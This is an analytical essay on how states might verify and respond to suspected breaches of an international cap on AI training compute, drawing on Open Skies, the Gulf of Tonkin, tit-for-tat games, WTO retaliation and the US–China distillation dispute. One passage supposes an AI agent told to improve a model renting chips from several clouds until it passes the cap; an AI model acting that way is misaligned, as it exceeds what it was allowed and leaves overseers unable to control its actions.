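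The two sides would also have to agree on what to count. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of precision. The Commission counts every operation equally, while the MIRI draft converts operations to a common 16-bit standard whenever that gives a higher total. The same run could therefore be legal under one rule and forbidden under the other.

### An experiment on matching force

Even with an agreed unit, two sides that sincerely try to match each other can escalate. Shergill, Bays and colleagues (2003) tested this in *Two Eyes for an Eye* with six pairs of people. Each person rested a left index finger under a small lever. A motor started the exchange by pressing on one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, roughly the weight of 25 grams. The two then took turns pressing on each other's fingers for three seconds. The researchers had told each person to match the force they had just felt,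 and neither knew the other's instructions.

The force rose significantly in all six pairs, by an average of 38 per cent on each turn, and this did not require either person to be angry or dishonest. Over eight turns, the force increased by 3.2 newtons, to more than thirteen times its starting level.

Shergill and colleagues looked for the cause in a second experiment, in which 12 people tried to reproduce a force on their own finger. They pressed too hard when they used their other hand directly, but were much more accurate with a joystick that controlled the motor. The proposed explanation is that the brain predicts the effects of the body's own movements and partly cancels them out, so a force people produce themselves feels about half as strong as the same force from outside. Six pairs is a small sample, but a later study of the same task, *Divisive attenuation based on noisy sensorimotor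 predictions accounts for excess variability*, also reports that healthy people consistently press too hard with a finger but not with a joystick or slider.

A government's engineers measure its training runs with meters rather than by feel, which is closer to using the joystick, so the 38 per cent figure can't be used to predict how fast an exchange between states would grow. The people in the experiment also had to keep pressing for all eight turns, couldn't negotiate and had no agreed limit to return to, whereas A and B could stop after one exchange.

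The arithmetic does carry over. If A and B sometimes overestimate each other's runs and sometimes underestimate them, the errors will partly cancel out over several rounds. If each side consistently counts its own compute more leniently than its rival's, the errors compound. The Commission's rules, for instance, let a developer leave out exploratory research and failed experiments in generating training data. A would be tempted to leave these out of its own total and include them in B's. If both sides left out a fifth of their own compute this way but counted all of the other's, each reply would be 25 per cent larger than the run it answered, and the third reply would be almost twice the size of the original breach.

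### The dispute over Open Skies

The United States and Russia had a long dispute of this kind over the Treaty on Open Skies, which lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's entire territory. The breach was partial, and it was clear who was responsible.

In 2014 Russia limited observation flights over Kaliningrad, a heavily militarised Russian region between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometres each. Flights from the airfield they used could normally cover 5,500 kilometres. *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints* (Reif and Bugos, 2020) reports that Russia blamed a Polish flight that had gone back and forth over the region and disrupted its only international airport. Russia also maintained that the limit was legal. Observers could still fly over Kaliningrad, but the United States considered 500 kilometres about half the distance needed to see all of it, according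 to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Conducts Special Open Skies Flight*.

The United States announced its response on 26 September 2017. According to the US State Department's 2020 compliance report, it limited Russian flights over Hawaii to 900 kilometres, stopped waiving certain air-safety rules for observation flights, and ended overnight stays at some of the airfields where Russian crews refuelled. A Pentagon spokeswoman, quoted in the Dayton Daily News article *Hawaii part of U.S. restrictions on Russian surveillance flights*, hoped the measures would "change Russia's calculus" and called them "reversible" if Russia returned to compliance.

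The 900-kilometre limit matched the 500-kilometre one more closely than it appears to. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that in early October, before the limit took effect, a Russian aircraft flew 894 nautical miles (1,656 kilometres) over Hawaii. The new limit would have allowed 54 per cent of that flight. Washington therefore seems to have matched the proportion of the view that it had lost, although it can't have based the limit on the October flight, which came after the announcement. Steffan Watkins, a researcher who follows the treaty, thought the Americans chose Hawaii for "maximum pain". A Russian aircraft had to travel there by way of Iceland, Canada and California, and would now have to make the journey twice to cover as much.

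Russia understood the purpose of the US measures but rejected the calculations behind them. The European Leadership Network (2020) lists Russia's complaints, including that the Hawaii limit itself broke the treaty and should have been at least 1,160 kilometres "if calculated correctly". The United States insisted that its measures complied.

Russia also preferred to measure by area. Reif and Bugos report that the United States had also restricted flights over a missile-defence site in Alaska. They cite a Russian claim that Western aircraft could still photograph 77 to 98 per cent of Kaliningrad, while Russia could observe only 2.7 per cent of Alaska. The comparison was hardly fair, since Alaska is more than a hundred times larger, and each government had used a measure that made it look like the injured party.

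In October 2017 Russia announced what it called "reciprocal" steps. It ended overnight stays for crews at three of its own airfields, applied its air-traffic rules strictly, and dropped some older arrangements that had made flights easier. The first two steps closely copied American measures. Russia was treating Washington's response as a new offence to be punished separately, instead of as a consequence of the Kaliningrad limit.

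Little changed for more than two years, and the restrictions both sides had announced in 2017 stayed in force. A separate dispute between Russia and Georgia prevented regular flights in 2018. In 2019 three missions tested the Kaliningrad limit, and Russia enforced it each time. That September Russia also stopped an American and Canadian crew from flying over a large military exercise.

Then, in February 2020, Russia allowed the United States, Estonia and Lithuania to fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad, five more than its limit. This small concession was about as hard to interpret as a small breach. One American ambassador called the flight "very cooperative", while Christopher Ford, a senior State Department official, thought it merely confirmed that Russia treated its obligations as guidelines. In *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Davis finds Russia's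 motives unclear but suggests that it may have wanted to influence the American debate about leaving the treaty.

The United States gave notice in May 2020 that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, and left on 22 November. Its matched restrictions had not restored full access to Kaliningrad, though they may have helped to gain the extra five kilometres. It would be unfair to blame the matching alone for this outcome, because Russia never accepted that it had broken the treaty, and the Trump administration had other objections, including a suspicion that Russia was using the flights to choose missile targets. The measures did at least stay limited, since neither government closed its skies to the other in reprisal.

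### What a state can't give back

Either government could have lifted its flight restrictions in a day. A matched training run is harder to reverse, because A and B can both return to the cap and still keep the models they trained above it. Earlier arms agreements could deal with forbidden stock more directly. Scher and colleagues point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 named the warships its members had to scrap. A rival can watch a battleship being broken up, but it can't check that every copy of a model is gone. For existing models, the MIRI draft only limits how much further anyone may train them, because developers have already published the weights of many.

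Even if B deleted its model, its engineers would remember which methods had worked at that scale. B could also have used the model to train a smaller one to imitate it (distillation), and the smaller model might fall well under the cap. Under the European Commission's rules, a developer doesn't have to count the compute that went into the larger "parent" model, or compute that helped only through lessons learnt by humans. These exclusions are reasonable for a regulator deciding which companies to supervise, but in an agreement between rivals they would let B use one forbidden model to produce a series of legal ones.

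If B can't hand back what it gained, A may be able to restore the balance only by gaining as much itself. This could be an argument for matching the breach if the agreement exists mainly to stop either side from getting ahead, but not if it exists to prevent dangerous models.

A also cannot undo a training run that turns out to be too large. If A sets a tariff too high, it can lower the tariff or refund the money. If A trains a model with 3×10^26 FLOP and then learns that B had used only 1.5×10^26, it cannot return the difference. B could reasonably claim a second run to catch up, and A would have trouble objecting.

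It would be safer for B to make up for its breach by holding back. If training methods improve threefold a year, B could give up large runs for a year while A caught up legally. This wouldn't produce another forbidden model, and A could shorten the penalty if it proved too harsh. However, B has to agree. The MIRI draft would let an executive council restrict a violator's AI work further or make it surrender hardware, but the council acts by consensus and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto its own punishment for breaking the cap.

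### Matching the amount or matching the clause

If B does a run at three times the compute cap, A can avoid most of the measurement problems by matching the clause B broke instead of the amount of compute B used. A suspends the cap for itself however far B exceeded it, so it doesn't need to estimate B's compute exactly or adjust for differences between their algorithms.

Suspending the same clause that was breached can be far too harsh a response to a small breach. If B goes 5 per cent over the cap and A suspends the whole cap, B faces a rival with no limit on its training because B did a day and a half of extra computing. Such a response would probably fail any legal test of proportionality, and B would suspect that A had been waiting for an excuse.

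A response that matches the breached clause may still require choosing a number. The United States answered a limit on flight distance with one of its own, so the subject of the complaint was obvious. But it still had to choose how many kilometres to allow, and Russia disputed the figure. A would face the same problem if it answered B's breach by raising its own cap instead of suspending the cap.

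An agreement with many small obligations gives A better options. The MIRI draft requires a state to report a medium-sized training run in advance, show inspectors the code and data, and provide copies of the model on request. If B admitted to an unreported run of 5×10^22 FLOP, A could carry out one run of about the same size without reporting it beforehand, tell B afterwards, and then go back to reporting. The exact size would matter little, because both runs would be far below 10^24 FLOP and neither side would gain a model it couldn't have trained with permission. B would have to take A's word for the size of the run or ask to inspect the records. If B's run exceeded 10^24 FLOP, A would have no such harmless way to copy the breach. It could withhold reports on its smaller runs, but that would look less like what B had done.

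## Ambiguous breaches and the risk of punishing an innocent rival

A government accused of secret training will usually deny it, and sometimes the denial will be true. A may punish something that never happened, that B's leaders didn't order, or that the agreement doesn't forbid. If A carries out a matched run and was wrong about the breach, A is the one that broke the cap.

### What A may have got wrong

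Large training runs are hard to hide completely. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that a cluster of thousands of advanced chips needs power, cooling and networking, and depends on a concentrated supply chain. An agreement could require operators of known data centres to hand over logs, and chips might one day certify the work they have done without revealing the training method.

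But the same cluster may serve customers, permitted research and military projects. To tell a forbidden run from the rest, inspectors might need to see B's chip usage, the traffic between chips and the training job itself. They would then also learn how B's best laboratory works and how fast B could mobilise its computing in a crisis. B therefore has a legitimate reason to refuse, so A can't treat a refusal as proof of a breach.

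Nuclear negotiators had the same trouble with underground tests, which seismologists couldn't always distinguish from earthquakes. In early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Each number reflected a government's judgement about how much doubt it could accept, and, as Daley notes, neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the governments signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

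Even if A proves that a run took place, B's government may not have ordered it. In 2016, officials in the Chinese city of Xi'an deceived their own central government by stuffing cotton into air-quality monitors to improve the readings. A laboratory with allies in a provincial government could similarly hide a training run. An AI agent might also breach the cap without any human deciding to. If a company told an agent to improve a model, the agent could rent chips from several cloud providers until the total passed the cap.

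Under the usual rules of state responsibility, private conduct counts as the state's own only if the state directed or controlled it. An AI agreement would probably oblige each government to stop its companies from breaking the cap, so B could still be guilty of negligence. A can hardly respond to negligence in kind, because a deliberate response would not be negligent.

The rule may also be unclear. Suppose two of B's companies each train a model with 0.9×10^26 FLOP and then merge the results. A will call this one run of 1.8×10^26 FLOP, and B will call it two legal ones. Daley asks how an agreement should count a run that developers spread across firms or countries, and there is no obvious answer. Reasoning models can also gain new abilities by using more computing when they answer questions, without a new training run, so B might obey the cap and still obtain what it was meant to prevent.

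### The quarrel over distillation

The United States and China already have a dispute of this kind over Chinese companies that train their models on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation. No agreement between the two governments covers distillation, so it isn't a breach in the sense used here, but it raises the same doubts.

In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around its access restrictions. Lawfare reports that Google described an attack using 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. In April a White House memo accused foreign entities, mostly in China,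 of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns". The same month Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that there was strong evidence of the practice.

Then in September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) and said the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness".

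China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she hadn't read the reports and credited China's progress to self-reliance, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis. The ministry also called distillation a common practice, said that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted.

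The ministry defends distillation as normal and makes little effort to deny it, so the dispute is mainly about whether anybody broke a rule. The American agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique, but object to the scale, the fraud and the evasion of access restrictions. Those restrictions are companies' terms of use, which bind customers and not China. Just Security considers it a novel legal question whether a model's answers can count as trade secrets. The article also addresses the charge of hypocrisy, since American laboratories trained on material scraped from websites, perhaps often against the sites' own terms. It argues that using tens of thousands of fake accounts is different, and that Washington has a security interest in stopping the practice whether or not American companies are innocent. That's a reasonable argument for protecting the models, but it won't persuade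 Beijing that China did anything wrong.

The agencies claimed only that Beijing probably knew about the distillation, not that Beijing had ordered it. Outsiders also can't easily measure how much a model gained from distillation, so even a government that was sure of the facts would struggle to choose a proportionate response.

Responding to distillation in kind would be pointless, because China offers many of its models openly and says that Americans are already distilling them. Washington's options have mostly been trade measures. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China’s military and intelligence*, reported in June that the White House had held back from blacklisting the company to avoid inflaming tensions. By late November Chinese developers faced new chip restrictions and a crackdown on distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs,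 distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing. It was hard to tell how much of this was punishment, as it had been with the chip controls of 2025.

### How often an alarm is real

Even with good monitoring, most of A's alarms may be false. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that B breaks the cap in a given period. A's monitors raise an alarm in 80 per cent of the periods when B breaks the cap and in 10 per cent of the periods when B complies. Over 1,000 periods, B breaks the cap in 50, and the monitors catch 40 of these breaches. B complies in the other 950, and the monitors raise 95 false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 alarms, or about 30 per cent, are real.

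How sure A is that B cheated after an alarm depends heavily on what A believed beforehand. An adviser who already thought it 50 per cent likely that B was cheating would be 89 per cent sure after the same alarm, and both advisers would have calculated correctly. Repeated checks make a false alarm against an innocent rival more likely. If the monitors reach a fresh verdict every month, B has a 72 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year of perfect compliance.

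A can't avoid this problem by scaling its response to its confidence that B breached the cap. If A is 30 per cent sure that B used 3×10^26 FLOP and responds with 30 per cent as much, it trains a model with 0.9×10^26 FLOP, which is under the cap and so doesn't punish B.

More evidence does help. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) studies alliances whose members vote on whether to retaliate, and compares voting rules by how often they would lead to retaliation after a real attack and after a false alarm. The same arithmetic works for a single state with several monitors. Suppose A has three monitors, each with the error rates above, and their mistakes are independent.

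| A responds if | Chance of responding to a real breach | Chance of responding when B complied | Chance that B is guilty when A responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any monitor raises an alarm | 99% | 27% | 16% |
| Two of the three do | 90% | 3% | 63% |
| All three do | 51% | 0.1% | 96% |

If A insisted on all three, it would almost never punish an innocent rival, but it would miss half of the real breaches. In Aambø's model, retaliation deters an attacker if its probability is at least gain / (gain + cost), where the gain is what the attacker gets if nobody responds and the cost is what it suffers if somebody does. If B's gain and cost are equal, A has to respond to at least half of all breaches, so requiring all three is just enough to deter B. If the gain is twice the cost, A has to respond to at least two-thirds, so requiring all three is not enough.

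In Aambø's simulations of a four-member alliance, a majority vote usually did best, and leaving the decision to one member did worst. But the simulations assume that errors are independent, which Aambø admits is highly unlikely in practice. A's monitors might all rely on the same mistaken belief about B's chips, in which case three alarms would be little stronger evidence of a breach than one.

### Tit-for-tat after a mistake

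Suppose A acts on one of the 95 false alarms and carries out its matched run. A thinks it is punishing a breach, but B knows that it kept to the cap, so to B, A appears to have committed the first breach. If answering in kind is good advice, B should now carry out a forbidden run too.

Game theorists know this problem from tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies whatever the other player did last. In the usual version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who cheat get 1 each. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the victim 0. Two tit-for-tat players who never make mistakes will cooperate forever and average 3. A single misreading by A has this effect:

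| Round | What A does | What B does | A's view | B's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Complies | Complies | B cheated | Both complied |
| 2 | Breaks the cap | Complies | A punished B | A cheated |
| 3 | Complies | Breaks the cap | B cheated again | B punished A |
| 4 | Breaks the cap | Complies | A punished B | A cheated again |

The players now take turns getting 5 and 0, for an average of 2.5, until one of them makes another mistake. That mistake may restore cooperation or leave both of them cheating. Over a long enough game, they spend a quarter of their time in each of the four possible combinations and average (5 + 3 + 1 + 0) / 4 = 2.25, the same as if they each chose moves by tossing a coin. Making errors rarer delays the decline but doesn't raise this long-run average. If each player errs once in 100 moves, the first mistake comes after about 50 rounds, which could be longer than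 an AI agreement lasts. If each errs once in ten, as A's monitors do, it comes after about five.

Per Molander worked out a remedy in 1985, which is to forgive some of the other player's offences. Too much forgiveness would invite cheating. A player who cheats once gets 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. If the other player retaliates two times out of three, the cheat then loses 3 with probability 2/3, an average loss of 2. So with these payoffs a player can forgive one offence in three before the other gains by cheating. When two such players meet, a mistake leads on average to only two further offences before one of them forgives. With an error rate of 1 per cent, they average about 2.97 per round.

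Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found in 1992 that this kind of generosity can also evolve. They simulated a population of different strategies in which the successful ones multiplied. Cheats did well at first, but strict tit-for-tat displaced them, and a generous version that forgave about a third of offences eventually took over.

A government that randomly overlooked one in three apparent breaches would struggle to justify this at home. The game also leaves out the lasting effects of a breach, which are important for AI. Its players start each round afresh, but a model that A trains by mistake in round 2 still exists in round 30.

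Another remedy is contrition. A player who knows that it cheated by accident accepts the punishment without hitting back, and cooperation resumes within two rounds. When Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod added random errors to a computer tournament in 1995, generosity worked very well against strategies that hadn't adapted to errors. Contrition worked even better against strategies that had adapted, and carried less risk of exploitation.

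But the errors in that tournament were mistakes in carrying out a move, so both players could see who had made them. Contrition would suit a case in which a laboratory broke the cap behind B's back, because B could investigate, admit the breach and accept A's response. It can't fix a false alarm, because A thinks it punished a cheat and B knows it did nothing wrong. Neither feels contrite, so they go through the rounds in the table just as strict tit-for-tat players would. For contrition to work, A would have to discover its mistake, admit that it had trained a forbidden model for no good reason, and then let B train one too.

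### Evidence that both sides can see

In August 1997 a small tremor near Russia's Arctic test site led American officials to suspect a secret nuclear explosion. Russia said it was an earthquake. Seismologists in several countries used their own recordings to place the tremor under the sea, about 130 kilometres from the site. By November the CIA had accepted that it wasn't nuclear. Russia didn't need others to take its word, because they could check the location themselves.

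Shared evidence can be useful even when it misleads. In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter described a cartel whose members can't see each other's output but can all see the market price. A low price may mean that somebody cheated, or only that customers bought less. The members agree to respond to a low price with a price war of fixed length and then return to restraint. In the model nobody cheats, and everybody knows it, because the threat of a price war deters them. Since they all see the same price, they know when the war starts and ends. An AI agreement could copy this by letting both sides exceed the cap for a fixed time after an alarm, but every false alarm would then add to the world's stock of dangerous models.

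The accused state has much less to judge by when the evidence is private. If A's case rests on a spy or an intercepted message, A may be unable to reveal the evidence without losing the source. B then can't tell whether A is honestly mistaken or made the accusation up. B's own knowledge is also private, since it knows it ordered nothing but has no document to prove it.

Daley proposes a jointly governed technical body that would receive authenticated records of chip use and request access when the records looked suspicious. Both governments would then argue over the same data. For B to agree, the records would have to show compliance without revealing much else. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says that whether this would work against a hostile state is conjecture.

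Better analysis may make agreement harder. If A's software can infer more from the same records, B will want to hand over fewer of them, and anyone in A who wants to reject the deal can then point to the doubts that remain. No technical protocol can settle who should judge ambiguous evidence.

### The Gulf of Tonkin

On 2 August 1964 three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the USS *Maddox*, an American destroyer gathering intelligence in the Gulf of Tonkin. A few nights earlier, South Vietnamese boats had shelled two North Vietnamese islands as part of a secret US-run programme, so the attack may have been a reply. President Johnson decided not to retaliate. His officials thought a local commander might have acted alone, and Johnson settled for a warning and a second destroyer.

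On the night of 4 August, in bad weather, the crews of both ships reported radar contacts and torpedoes, and fired into the dark for hours. The patrol's commander, Captain John Herrick, soon cabled that freak weather and overeager sonar operators might explain many of the reports, and that nobody on the *Maddox* had seen an enemy. He said Washington should evaluate everything before it acted. James Stockdale, a navy pilot who flew over the ships that night, saw no boats either. But American listening posts had picked up North Vietnamese messages that seemed to confirm the attack, and these convinced the defence secretary, Robert McNamara. The next day American aircraft flew 64 sorties against torpedo-boat bases and an oil depot. On 7 August, with only two senators opposed, Congress authorised Johnson to use force in South-East Asia.

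The second attack almost certainly never happened. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the National Security Agency, reviewed the intercepts and concluded that there was no attack on 4 August, and that the agency had left out most of the messages that contradicted the story. The agency released his study in 2005. Vo Nguyen Giap, North Vietnam's defence minister at the time of the incident, had told McNamara in 1995 that there was no attack that day.

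Schelling admired the reprisal, calling it "an expressive bit of repartee" in a passage from *Arms and Influence* that Ellsberg (1970) quotes in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*. It fit the supposed offence closely. Torpedo boats were said to have attacked American ships, so American aircraft struck torpedo boats and their bases, promptly and for one day only. Schelling published this in 1966, long before Hanyok's findings, so he can't be blamed for getting the facts wrong.

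Hanoi's leaders, however, knew that they had ordered no second attack. They had seen Johnson decline to retaliate for the real one, on 2 August, and then bomb their coast three days later. They might have guessed that the bombing was a late punishment for that attack, or that Washington wanted an excuse to widen the war. The second guess had some basis, since American officials had drafted a congressional resolution months earlier. By the end of the year Hanoi was sending whole units of its regular army south. It had been moving toward this since the previous winter, so the air strikes can't fully explain it.

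Ellsberg, who started work at the Pentagon on the day of the supposed attack, points out that Washington had carefully presented the strikes as an answer to attacks on Americans. It then did not respond when the Viet Cong, the communist guerrillas in the South, attacked an American air base at Bien Hoa in November and officers' quarters in Saigon in December. Between August and December, Hanoi saw Washington leave three real attacks unanswered and retaliate for one that didn't happen. Ellsberg attributes the inaction to the presidential election, in which Johnson was running against a candidate who favoured bombing. This explains the inaction in November better than the inaction in December, when the election was over.

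### What the later bombing was meant to convey

American officials went on thinking of bombing as a form of communication. Rosen (1982), in *Vietnam and the American Theory of Limited War*, describes three options a government working group drew up in November 1964. The first was tit-for-tat, with strikes on the North whenever the enemy attacked Americans in the South. The second was a "full squeeze" of heavy bombing until the United States got what it wanted. The third, which Johnson's policy most closely resembled, was a gradual increase in bombing combined with offers to talk.

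The State Department's head of policy planning, Walt Rostow, complained that colleagues were thinking too much about the damage and too little about "the signal we wish to send". John McNaughton, who drafted the options, wanted Moscow and Beijing to understand that the United States didn't mean to destroy North Vietnam. When the first Marines were about to land in 1965, he tried to send a lighter airborne brigade instead. The *Pentagon Papers*, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, infer that he thought the Marines' heavy equipment would suggest that they had come to stay. It seems unlikely that anyone in Hanoi would have drawn such a fine distinction.

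The American bombing of North Vietnam began in February 1965 as a reprisal for an attack on an American base at Pleiku. Within a month it had become a campaign that lasted more than three years. A state therefore has at least one precedent for suspecting that a reprisal is the first step in something larger.

Ellsberg argues that the signals were "vague and contradictory" for reasons that better theory couldn't have fixed. Johnson's advisers disagreed about what to demand from Hanoi and didn't want to commit to terms they might have to abandon, so nobody spelled out the demands. Hanoi's leaders focused more on American politics and concluded correctly that the public wouldn't support an endless war. Rosen blames the signalling approach itself. He argues that it distracted officials from working out how to win on the ground, and that it appealed to them partly because sending a signal was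 easier than making a decision.

Ellsberg and Rosen differ less than this suggests. Ellsberg thinks bombing of this kind had essentially no chance of making Hanoi give in, and Rosen doubts that even the heavier bombing the generals wanted would have ended the war on American terms. Limited intent may have been one of the few things the bombing conveyed, but conveying it didn't help because Hanoi cared more about winning than Washington did.

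Ellsberg doubts that officials got the policy from Schelling, since some of them had proposed it in 1961, but he considers Vietnam a fair test of the theory. He thinks the theorists greatly exaggerated how clearly governments can signal, because they imagined each government as a single person. The training-cap example makes the same mistake with A and B.

### Waiting for proof

A could avoid a mistake like Tonkin by waiting until it was sure, but a guilty B would use that time to advance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much time A might have. In its model, a leader and a follower pause their AI development for 36 months, with the follower six months behind. If the follower secretly resumes at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up, because most of its progress comes from absorbing the leader's ideas and there is less to absorb as the gap closes. But both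 sides keep adding chips during the pause, and their computing power doubles every six months. A follower that waits a year before cheating can therefore catch up in 8.6 months, and one that waits two years needs only 5.7. The leader has to detect the cheating and respond within that time.

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. A country that breaks out without an answer gets 3.2, and one that stays paused while its rival breaks out gets 0.6. Monitoring produces findings at a rate of *m* per month, so it catches a breakout within a window of *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Cheating doesn't pay if

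m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. Compliance is worth 1.5 more to each side than a race, and monitoring lowers each side's payoff by 27*m*, so neither will accept more than 1.5/27, or 0.0556, findings a month. The monitoring needed to deter cheating reaches that limit at a critical window of 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on deterring cheating takes more monitoring than the agreement is worth.

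These numbers are illustrative, not predictions. Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and says there is no evidence to guide the values the two countries place on survival and control. The result is sensitive to the model's inputs. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the last workable date to month 31.8, while doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would work at the original monitoring cost.

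The model also has no false findings, and both sides see every finding, so A's problem here does not arise. Gan acknowledges that false findings and private monitoring could make cooperation harder. The model's treatment of delay gives a rough idea of how much harder. If the leader needs a month to restart its programme after a finding, the last workable date moves from month 18.9 to 14.8, and with two months it moves to 10.9. A month spent making sure that an alarm was real would presumably move the date by about as much as a one-month restart delay.

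Gan's payoffs also suggest how sure A should be that B is cheating before it restarts its programme. Suppose A restarts because of a false alarm, and B then does the same. A gets 1.0 instead of 2.5, a loss of 1.5. If A does nothing about a real breakout, it gets 0.6 instead of 1.0, a loss of only 0.4. A should therefore restart only if it is more than 1.5/1.9, or 79 per cent, sure that B is cheating. A single alarm makes A only 30 per cent sure. A second independent alarm would raise that to 77 per cent, still slightly too low, and a third to 96 per cent.

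Such a demanding standard can still deter cheating. In Gan's example, the leader has to catch only 32 per cent of breakouts to make cheating unattractive, and three monitors that all had to agree would catch 51 per cent if they reported in time. But the punishment in that example is a full return to racing. A single matched run would hurt B much less, so A would have to catch more breaches to deter them. A matched run would also do less harm if A were wrong, so A could reasonably act on weaker evidence.

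The urgency depends on what A thinks it has found. Daley warns that if monitors detect a run only after B has trained and copied the model, A learns of it too late to prevent it. But this also makes the decision to punish somewhat less urgent. If B is in the middle of a breakout, every month matters. If B carried out one oversized run last spring and has kept to the cap since, A can take the summer to check, because the model will exist whatever A does.

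## Rules and messages that make a response easier to read

Even if A takes the summer to check its evidence and turns out to be right, B still has to work out what A's response means. A response that resembles the breach helps B see which act A is punishing, but is less help in judging where the punishment will stop. Rules that both states accepted beforehand could make that limit clearer, and so could a message from A sent with the response.

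### How trade officials retaliate

Trade officials already work under rules of this kind. The World Trade Organization's Dispute Settlement Understanding requires a member to take its complaint to a panel rather than declare for itself that another member has broken its promises. If it wins, it must give the loser a reasonable time to comply. If the loser still doesn't comply, the winner can ask permission to suspend some of its own promises in return.

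The winner should first retaliate in the sector where the violation happened. If that wouldn't be "practicable or effective", it may retaliate in another sector under the same agreement or, if the case is serious enough, under a different agreement. It must give reasons for leaving the original sector, and the harm it does must be equivalent to the harm it suffered. If the loser disputes the amount of harm, an arbitrator sets it, and the winner must wait for that decision before retaliating. The retaliation must end once the loser complies.

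A state facing a penalty therefore knows which act led to it, how large it will be and how to end it, whatever form it takes. "Same sector" is much looser here than it would have been for Schelling. All goods count as one sector, so a tariff on cheese would be a like-for-like response to a rule about bananas.

One of the longest WTO disputes was about bananas. Ecuador, the United States and three other countries complained in 1996 about Europe's import rules. They won the following year, but thought the revised rules of 1999 were still illegal. That November Ecuador asked to suspend obligations worth $450 million. According to *EC* (2000), the WTO's arbitration report, Ecuador said it couldn't retaliate effectively against European goods, and proposed to act against European wholesalers and intellectual property. On 18 May 2000 the WTO allowed it to suspend obligations worth $201.6 million,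 covering goods, services and intellectual property, as European Sources Online's *Ecuador wins on banana sanctions* (2000) reported.

Ecuador had still not used its right to retaliate on intellectual property eight years later, according to IP-Watch's *Panel* (2008). The European Commission's *WT/DS27* dates Europe's settlement with Ecuador to 30 April 2001. Ecuador's threat may have helped bring about that settlement, but Europe had settled nineteen days earlier with the United States, which had its own permission to retaliate, worth $191.4 million.

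Brazil's dispute with the United States over cotton subsidies is better evidence that a threat in another field can work. The WTO authorised $829 million of retaliation. Brazil planned to take $591 million through tariffs on goods and $238 million through intellectual property and services, according to IP-Watch's *The US Cotton Case* (2010). The United States then agreed to a deal under which Brazil held off retaliating. The Carnegie Endowment (2010) thought the threat to intellectual property and services was most likely the turning point. American patents have no visible connection with cotton, but the purpose of the threat was clear to Washington.

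The arbitrators also reduced the amounts. In the bananas dispute, Ecuador got 45 per cent of what it had asked for, and the United States got 37 per cent of the $520 million it had requested. *Enforcing Trade Rules Without a Sheriff* (Vidigal and Coelho, 2025) describes a dispute over Canadian aircraft subsidies in which Brazil asked for $3.36 billion and got $248 million, about 7 per cent. Governments may ask for too much because they expect an arbitrator to cut the figure. Still, B would be right to distrust any number that A had calculated alone.

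An AI agreement couldn't easily copy this system. Ecuador waited more than four years after the first complaint for permission to retaliate, but in Gan's model a cheating rival needs at most a year to catch up. The system also depends on judges whom both sides accept. The United States has blocked every appointment to the WTO's appeal court, so since 2020 a losing state has been able to prevent a final ruling by appealing to a court with no judges. Vidigal and Coelho count 25 authorisations to retaliate up to 2020 and two since, both in 2022. A government seems unlikely to accept judges on its most advanced AI if it won't accept them on cotton or steel.

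### What the law of countermeasures allows

Without a special court, A and B would fall back on the general law of state responsibility. It allows countermeasures, which are normally illegal acts that a state may take because another state broke the law first. A matched run would have to qualify as a countermeasure because it breaks the cap. A tariff might not have to, since raising tariffs would be unfriendly but legal if A had never promised B low ones.

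The best-known case is a 1978 dispute between the United States and France. Pan Am wanted to fly from the American west coast to Paris by way of London, where passengers would change to a smaller aircraft. France believed that its 1946 air agreement with the United States forbade this, and on 3 May it refused to let the passengers off in Paris. The next day the United States proposed arbitration. It also started work on an order, issued on 31 May, that barred French airlines from flying to the west coast by way of Montreal for as long as the French ban lasted. The order closely matched the ban, since each closed a route between Paris and the west coast that stopped in a third country. The two governments signed an arbitration agreement in July, and the order never took effect.

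In the *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978), the Arbitral Tribunal upheld the American order. It held that a countermeasure must have "some degree of equivalence" with the alleged breach, but that one can judge proportionality only by approximation. The tribunal had to weigh the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses, because the United States had similar air agreements with many other countries and France's reading could have spread to them.

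A could use the same argument if B exceeded the training cap by 5 per cent, claiming that the precedent mattered more than a day and a half of computing. The argument is reasonable, but it makes A's response harder to interpret, because B can't check how much compute a principle is worth the way it can compare two amounts of compute.

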